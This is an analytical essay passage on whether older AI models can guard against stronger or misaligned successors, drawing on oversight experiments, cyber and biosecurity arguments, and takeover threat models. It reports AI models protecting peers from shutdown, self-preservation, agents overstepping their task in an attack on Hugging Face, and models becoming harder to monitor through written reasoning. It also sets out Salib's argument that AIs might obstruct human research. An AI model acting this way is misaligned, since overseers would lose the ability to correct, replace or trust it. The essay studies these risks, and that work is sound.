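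An older model might do better as a guard. Noticing an intruder is a different task from breaking in, and the Zero Energy test didn't measure it. But a faster attacker would leave the guard less time to notice it, so the guard would catch fewer intruders even if its own ability stayed the same. Suppose a model watching the network has a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in each hour. It would have a 99% chance of catching GPT-6 Astra during its median run of 42.6 hours. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance would be 80% during its median run of 15.4 hours and 43% during its fastest run of 5 hours and 18 minutes. A better attacker might also be harder to notice in any given hour.

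The older model can also do plenty of routine work, such as looking for forgotten machines, checking whether an update breaks other software, and helping adapt a published repair to an old program. If somebody with a newer model has found a flaw and published the repair, the defender only has to install it. A hospital can therefore benefit from the newest model without having access to it, as long as its suppliers have access and its staff install the repairs those suppliers send.

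Defenders have some advantages that do not depend on the quality of their AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that computer conflict favours defence and nine that it favours attack. Defenders design their own networks, can watch what happens on them, and outnumber attackers. Attackers need to succeed only once, and they choose whom to attack and when. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer to which side it helps. This is more convincing than a general claim for either side, because the browser's maker and the hospital would have very different chances of stopping the same attackers.

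Many successful attacks still exploit weaknesses that defenders have known about for years. In its annual report, the NCSC says that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro. Stronger login methods, tested backups and removing unnecessary internet connections protect against much of this, and none of them requires a frontier model. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says that the tools to protect Britain from AI-powered attacks already exist but that organisations need to adopt them much more urgently.

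These basic measures may become less effective as attackers get better models. Haigh thinks the newest models could perhaps already break into some British companies' networks on their own, but he warns against concluding that they can defeat any well-protected organisation or a capable security team. Attackers have recently used AI against the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's abilities during 2027, so the time defenders have before attackers catch up is already running out.

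### Harms that a better model cannot repair

Software is unusually easy to repair. Someone who understands a flaw can often fix it within days and send the fix to millions of machines. Biology has no equivalent, because someone who understands how a virus makes people ill may still not know how to treat them safely, and a treatment can't be sent over the internet.

Pilz and colleagues therefore warn that a better model may not be enough in biotechnology. The field may favour attackers so strongly that defensive tools made with leading developers' models fail even against attacks designed with weaker ones. Toner thinks that one generation of AI might, to some extent and in some cases, be able to develop vaccines against viruses engineered with the help of the previous generation.

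Suppose the better model reduces the time needed to design a vaccine from three months to one day. If testing, manufacture and delivery take another nine months, the total falls only from twelve months to about nine. The defender also needs a vaccine that is safe for almost everyone, while the attacker needed the weaker model's help with only one virus.

If defence may be impossible, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare early to restrict the spread of the dangerous capability. Toner's objection to permanent restrictions still applies, because the cost of matching a fixed capability keeps falling. But a delay of even two or three years would give governments time to stockpile protective equipment, which can work against a virus even if no model can yet help treat it.

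## Weaker AI systems against a stronger one

Repaired software helps against criminals and also against a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals neither its makers nor its users intended. But such an AI may be more capable than any system its opponents can rely on. It could also deceive the people who run it, choose when to act and change its plans when they respond. Nobody has yet had to fight a system far more capable than people, so most of the evidence consists of arguments, historical comparisons and games between existing models.

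### A specialist against a generalist

In February 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, proposed a defence in a post he labelled as not really serious. He wrote that engineers could already build machines with superhuman ability at one narrow task, such as a $30 toy that wins at chess. If someone built a malevolent general AI, others could build a specialised one whose only purpose was to destroy it. LeCun assumed that both would have the same computing power, but the general AI would have to spend part of its resources on taking over the world, while the specialist could use all of its resources to fight.

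*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) responded to everything in LeCun's post except the joke. Muehlhauser had directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. LeCun had written that an AI would take over the world only if somebody designed it to be malevolent. Muehlhauser replied that he knew of nobody who worried about malevolence. The worry is that an AI will harm people as a side effect of pursuing something else. That possibility also weakens LeCun's defence, because somebody has to recognise the general AI as an enemy before sending the specialised AI to attack it. People have little reason to attack a system that seems helpful and makes them money.

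The joke still contains a serious argument for older AI, which is that a system can be much less capable overall and yet better at the one task that decides the contest. If a specialist and a general AI have equal computing power, and the general AI uses a fifth of its power to defend itself, the specialist can devote five times as much to the contest. But if the general AI controls ten times as many computers, it can devote twice as much as the specialist and still have 80% of its resources left for other things.

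The specialist also needs the contest to stay the same. The rules of chess stay fixed during a game, but a general AI that is losing one kind of fight can start another. It may also have copied itself. If there are 100 copies and the specialist has an independent 99% chance of finding each, the chance of finding them all is only 37%, and one survivor could make more. Rapid progress can also make specialists out of date before they are ready. If engineers need six months to build and test a specialist and a new general AI appears every four months, each specialist will be ready two months after its target's successor appears.

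### Outnumbering a superintelligence

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025), in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence if aligned ones, which follow the rules people set for them, are collectively more powerful. In his view, the outcome depends on relative power. North Korea, with an estimated 50 or more nuclear bombs, is poor and isolated today, but it might well have ruled the world if it had been transported back 200 years. Barak accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals would doom humanity if that were its goal.

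The example is much less encouraging for a defence with older technology. North Korea's neighbours and their allies have weapons at least as modern as its own, and they can threaten to retaliate. The world of 200 years ago had far more people and land than North Korea, but only muskets and sailing ships, and Barak expects that it would have lost to North Korea. His comparison suggests that many systems of roughly the attacker's generation could defend against it, but that numbers would not make up for a very large capability gap.

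Barak treats computing power as a rough measure of intelligence and divides it among attackers, defenders and people with ordinary commercial aims. Suppose defenders use 5% of the world's computing power and a rogue AI has 1%. To match them, the AI must use its share five times as efficiently. If it could double its efficiency every month while the defenders' efficiency stayed the same, it would catch up in about ten weeks. The defenders' larger share therefore gives them a margin of safety, but rapid self-improvement could quickly erase it.

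He has other reasons for optimism. Large attacks may be disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people at once is much harder than killing the same number in many small attacks. He also doubts that attackers are usually short of intelligence, and thinks that in cases such as Pearl Harbor the defenders could often have used more of it. These are good reasons to doubt that a slightly superior AI could kill everyone. They are less reassuring about an AI that tries to gain control, because it might succeed without a large attack by first making itself indispensable.

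Barak expects AI to improve gradually and unevenly, with no clear moment when it becomes generally superhuman. That would help defenders by keeping the strongest system close to its rivals in capability. But he expects no pause between the first AI that can do expert safety research and the widespread use of powerful AI agents. He therefore wants developers to always devote a fixed and fairly large share of their computing power to safety, instead of waiting for an AI scientist to solve the problem.

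### Capable enough to help, too weak to take over

An older AI might be most useful before the dangerous one exists. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI systems can greatly improve people's defences but have no realistic way to take power from humanity. Such systems could secure computer networks, watch for rogue AI and help to develop protection against engineered diseases. Carlsmith puts most emphasis on alignment research, which aims to make later systems behave as people intend. Like a vaccine, the weaker system would prepare people for a stronger version, which it may never meet itself.

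The time available depends on how fast AI passes through this range. Suppose AI becomes very useful for defence when it scores 60 on some ability scale and could take over when it scores 80. If scores rise by 5 points a month, defenders have four months. If AI systems start doing much of the AI research at that point and scores rise by 20 points a month, defenders have one month. A three-month pause at a score of 65 would let them use the helpful systems for three months longer. A pause at 50 would give them three more months to prepare, but without that help. Carlsmith notes, however, that practice at pausing early might make a later pause easier.

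Better defences can also widen the range. If secure networks and careful monitoring raised the score needed for takeover from 80 to 90, the defenders in the fast case would gain another two weeks, which they could use to improve the defences again. Carlsmith hopes that this cycle of safety improvements can keep pace with the cycle in which AI systems help build more capable ones. If it can't, people will have to slow the second cycle.

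The sweet spot may not exist, because an AI clever enough to transform alignment research might already be clever enough to take over. Developers might also fail to get useful work from it, or be unable to tell good research from bad, and a misaligned AI might do poor safety work on purpose while doing everything else well. Some researchers believe AI will be unhelpful or unsafe for this job until humans make radical progress on alignment by themselves. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on the idea before seriously trying it. That seems right, provided the attempt doesn't become a reason to build the more dangerous system sooner.

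In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, regards defence against other AI as the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to recruit people by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing them. He thinks defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

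Older models are better suited to some of these three jobs than others. They can repair infrastructure in advance. Stopping an agent in real time requires a system that can notice and respond before the agent finishes, so a much slower defender could fail. Inventing new protection may require abilities that the older model lacks. Pachocki's case is for defending with newer models, generation N or N+1, which faces the same difficulty as a shield made of nanomachines and adds the risk that the AI may not be on the defenders' side.

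He warns that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. His employer, OpenAI, sells the kind of models he wants defenders to have, so his argument for building them deserves some suspicion. His call for voluntary slowdowns and compulsory safety standards is more persuasive because it goes against OpenAI's commercial interest.

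### Why people might lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that building a superintelligence would be fatal. The online supplement to "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "a dicey affair" to try to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs. Yudkowsky has long used chess to explain why he is confident about the result without knowing how it would come about. A beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that he will lose, but he can't predict the program's moves, because anyone who could would play equally well.

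Against a stronger AI, people would start with nearly all the world's factories, power stations and soldiers, whereas chess players start with equal forces. Given plenty of time to think, a grandmaster who loses every even game against the best chess programs would usually beat one that started without its queen. Greater numbers can help too, though less than one might expect. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet, but he said he had never put so much effort into a game. The voters had a day for each move, while defenders facing an AI that thinks far faster than people might not have time to pool their ideas or use their extra forces.

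Malo Bourgon, also of MIRI, argued similarly on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a system as far beyond humans as humans are beyond ants could develop technology people would struggle to imagine, and would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. The podcast's host compared this to a group with guns meeting a group with swords, and thought the group with swords would always lose. The Zulu victory at Isandlwana is a counterexample, but the Zulus won only because they could get close. Ants have no comparable way to stop a person from building a house on their nest.

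If the gap is that large, the conclusion is almost obvious. Much of the disagreement is about whether a gap could grow that large before anyone noticed or other systems caught up. Yudkowsky and Soares's view is strongest if one AI improves very rapidly in secret, and weaker if several developers stay within a few months of one another. However, the Zero Energy tests suggest that even a few months can matter a great deal.

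### Defenders have to obey the law

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, describe another disadvantage for defenders, one unrelated to intelligence. A rogue AI could steal money, break into computers and spread across borders. A defensive AI that does what its owners intend would have to stay within the law, because its owners would be liable if it didn't. The law might therefore prevent LeCun's good AI from stopping the bad one even if it were able to.

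The powers of a defensive AI would depend on who ran it. A security company could protect its clients' computers but would have few rights to act on anyone else's. The police could do more, but only within their own territory and usually only after someone broke the law. An army could act abroad, where another government might treat its action as an attack. If a rogue AI can copy itself to another country in an hour and the defenders need a day to get permission to follow it, it can always move again before they arrive.

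Governments could give defensive AI wider powers in advance, but Barten and Martin point out that these powers might themselves threaten citizens. They also recognise that staying legal has benefits. Lawful defenders can openly hire people, buy computers and get help from the authorities, while a rogue AI has to do much of this in secret. These advantages could outweigh the freedom to break laws over months, but they would matter much less in a contest that lasts a few hours.

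Their other objection concerns what they call the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defenders lose even if they succeed in every other domain. This is an observation rather than a mathematical theorem, but it shows the limits of defending in layers, because an extra layer helps only on the routes it guards. If there are five separate routes to a takeover, each guarded by one layer that holds 90% of the time, the chance that all five hold is 59%.

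Barten and Martin think attackers currently have a strong advantage in biology and a moderate one in computer security. They call these assessments speculative, and they used AI to help write the essay. The biological estimate does fit the earlier evidence that vaccines take far longer to deliver than software fixes. One reader, Seth Herd, thought the measures they propose might gain months or years against AI of roughly human ability but would fail against a superintelligence that can innovate and plan far better than people.

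Rapid progress could also help the defenders in one way. Barten and Martin quote the philosopher Toby Ord's suggestion that an AI due for replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. It would be stronger if it waited, but its makers might switch it off first. Frequent replacement could therefore lead to early, clumsy attempts that people can defeat and learn from. This would help only if the first attempt failed and developers took the warning seriously.

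### How well do weaker models supervise stronger ones?

People could use weaker models to supervise a stronger AI from the start, instead of fighting it after it escapes. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of success depends on the capability gap. They had AI models play four games, each with a guard that tries to maintain oversight and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and rated every model separately in each role.

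The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is G and the opponent's is H, the guard's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A guard with an equal rating has a 50% chance, and one 400 points behind has about a 9% chance. For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. On that scale, a 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. A model and its immediate successor have usually been much closer than that, so a guard 400 points behind is more like a model several releases behind.

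Engels and colleagues measured how ratings in each game changed with general ability, fitted lines to the results, and used those lines to estimate the guard's success at a 400-point gap in general ability.

| Game | The guard's task | Guard's estimated success | What greater general ability did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players find the one who is secretly against them | 13.5% | Helped guards more than opponents |
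| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Helped the judge but not the debaters |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% | Helped opponents more than guards |
| Wargames | Prevent a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% | Helped guards but not opponents |

Weak supervision achieved almost nothing in Debate, even though its 51.7% success rate is by far the highest, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. A guard who acts at random almost never wins the other games, so the 13.5% for Mafia reflects more skill than the 51.7% for Debate. It would still be a terrible result for a safety system. For comparison, American nuclear regulators want the chance of reactor core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year.

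The outcome depends on the game as well as on the gap in ability between guard and opponent. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents did little better than break even against the weakest guards. But as general ability rose, opponents improved much faster than guards, so the guards' early advantage would eventually disappear. More capable opponents did better because they were more likely to produce a flaw that worked, not because they hid their flaws better. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for forms of supervision in which the guard starts with an advantage and gains more from additional ability than its opponent does.

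### Supervising in small steps

The estimates in the table already assume that the defenders divide a large gap in capability into smaller ones where that helps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one. If this succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next. This is the stronger form of the N−1 argument, in which each generation becomes the defence against its successor.

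In a hypothetical game, ratings rise point for point with general ability, and the guard has a 400-point advantage against an equally capable opponent. The defenders need to supervise a model 800 points above their own.

| Number of steps | General gap at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
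| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier, but every one of them has to succeed. In this example four steps are best, and even then the defenders fail two times out of three. Engels and colleagues find that a single step is best if the game favours the opponent at equal ability. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a misaligned model that passed as trustworthy at the second step would be the guard at the third.

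New generations would continue to arrive after these steps, so the risk would add up over time. If p is the chance that supervision fails with each new generation, and a new one arrives every τ months, the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half is:

τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

With a 10% chance of failure and a new generation every four months, this is about 26 months. Slowing down to one generation a year would extend it to about six and a half years. Reducing the chance of failure to 1% while keeping the four-month pace would extend it to 23 years. Better supervision helps more than slower progress in this example, but slower progress might give researchers time to improve the supervision.

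The experiments are better evidence that results vary greatly between tasks, and that a larger gap usually makes the supervisor less successful, than they are for any of these percentages. None of the percentages estimates the chance that people will lose control of a real AI. The success rates come from fitted lines, not direct tests of a weak guard against a much stronger opponent, and the lines assume that ability in each game keeps rising without limit. The games are simple, and an AI that escapes in a story might not be able to escape in reality. The opponents were deceptive because the researchers told them to be. A model that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it, while a company's real defences could include many guards, human experts and ordinary security. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly measure how much people like a model's style.

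### Which side would the older AI be on?

A defending AI is worse than useless if it helps the AI it is meant to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI does not acquire the preferences of whoever builds it. If they are right, well-meaning developers who race to build a defender first may only add a second misaligned superintelligence.

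An older model is safer in this respect because it is weaker and people have watched it for longer. But its good behaviour in ordinary use may not last in a fight with another AI. Pachocki describes the central problem of alignment as generalisation, meaning whether a model carries its values into situations unlike those in its training. His example is an incident this year in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents respected a limit on manipulating people but took other actions outside their task, violating values they had learned in other settings. Defending people against a more capable AI would be even less familiar.

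Developers have tried to check for hidden aims by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on this method less and less, partly because newer models can do more without writing anything down. This is a reason to use older models as guards, because people can follow their reasoning more easily, but the guards will also have less written reasoning to read when they examine newer models.

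*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) reports that all eight leading models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down, although nobody had told them to. The rate reached 99% in some conditions. The models did this even for a partner that had been uncooperative, though less often. An older AI that protected a newer one in this way would be a poor judge of whether people should shut the newer one down.

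In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down*, Kahn (2026) reports that the researchers do not know why the models protected each other. The models might have been acting out a role, repeating patterns from their training data or applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm. Google DeepMind had earlier found that models in similar tests tried to preserve themselves mainly when their instructions stressed the importance of reaching a goal. Dawn Song, who led the new research, told Kahn that her team's instructions contained no such language. The experiments are good evidence that a model may try to keep another model running. But the models were only protecting a partner from shutdown in a fictional company, and nobody has shown that they would join an attack on humanity.

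Shared loyalties could also cause correlated failures, because several AI guards might all let the newer system through. Using models from different developers may help, but these experiments tested models from several American and Chinese companies, and all of them showed the same behaviour. Simple safeguards that involve no AI, such as a switch that only people can operate, don't share this weakness.

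In a discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, programmer Vitalik Buterin's reply to a scenario about the near future of AI, one reader suggested that misaligned AIs may be tolerable as long as the most powerful AIs at any time are not misaligned. That is plausible, since strong trustworthy systems could restrain weaker untrustworthy ones. But the N−1 argument requires weaker systems to restrain the strongest.

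### Would an older AI oppose its successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib gives a reason to expect that an older AI would side against a newer one. He argues that an improved AI would threaten the original for the same reasons that advanced AI threatens people. The improved AI might have different goals and be better at achieving them. Other writers on AI risk often assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib uses words such as "fear" metaphorically, to mean only that the AI would act as if it were afraid.

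Copying the original's instructions would not solve the problem, because an AI can learn a goal slightly different from the one its training rewards. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys. Training always included more chests than keys. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI collected all the keys, including those it had no use for. Salib imagines a factory AI that is rewarded for making paper clips and comes to value bending metal. An improved version might find that casting paper clips is more efficient and come to value casting. The improved version would make more paper clips, but the original would have lost what it valued.

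Whether an AI holds back depends on which of three abilities it acquires first: recognising this risk, improving itself, or making an improved version share its goals. Salib expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the risk, only a few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that AI progress would level off for a time at around human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs. People and AIs would then both be working on alignment, and people would have a fair chance of solving it first.

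This would keep the capability gap small and give defenders more time, which is about the best help an older AI could give. But as Salib points out, people could still build the more capable system themselves. Developers already use AI in their research, and Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development. This suggests that AI research could pass through human-level ability without the pause Salib predicts. It doesn't refute his argument, which concerns AIs that understand their own goals and can see how a successor's might differ. Today's models may do the work without any such goals.

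An AI that avoids creating a successor to protect its own goals isn't necessarily loyal to people. Human developers who plan to retrain or replace it threaten those goals too. Salib suggests that several such AIs might cooperate to obstruct human research on more capable systems, which he thinks could save people from their own mistakes. But this would mean that developers had already lost control of the AIs they were relying on. If those AIs solved alignment first, they could build much more powerful successors that shared their goals instead of ours.

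Salib's argument suggests that an older AI might exaggerate the danger of a successor it fears, while the experiments on protecting other models suggest that it might conceal the danger to protect the successor. Defenders could learn something from an older model's warnings if they first tested it on newer models whose faults they already knew. If it condemned every successor or approved them all, its judgments would not help defenders tell dangerous models from safe ones.
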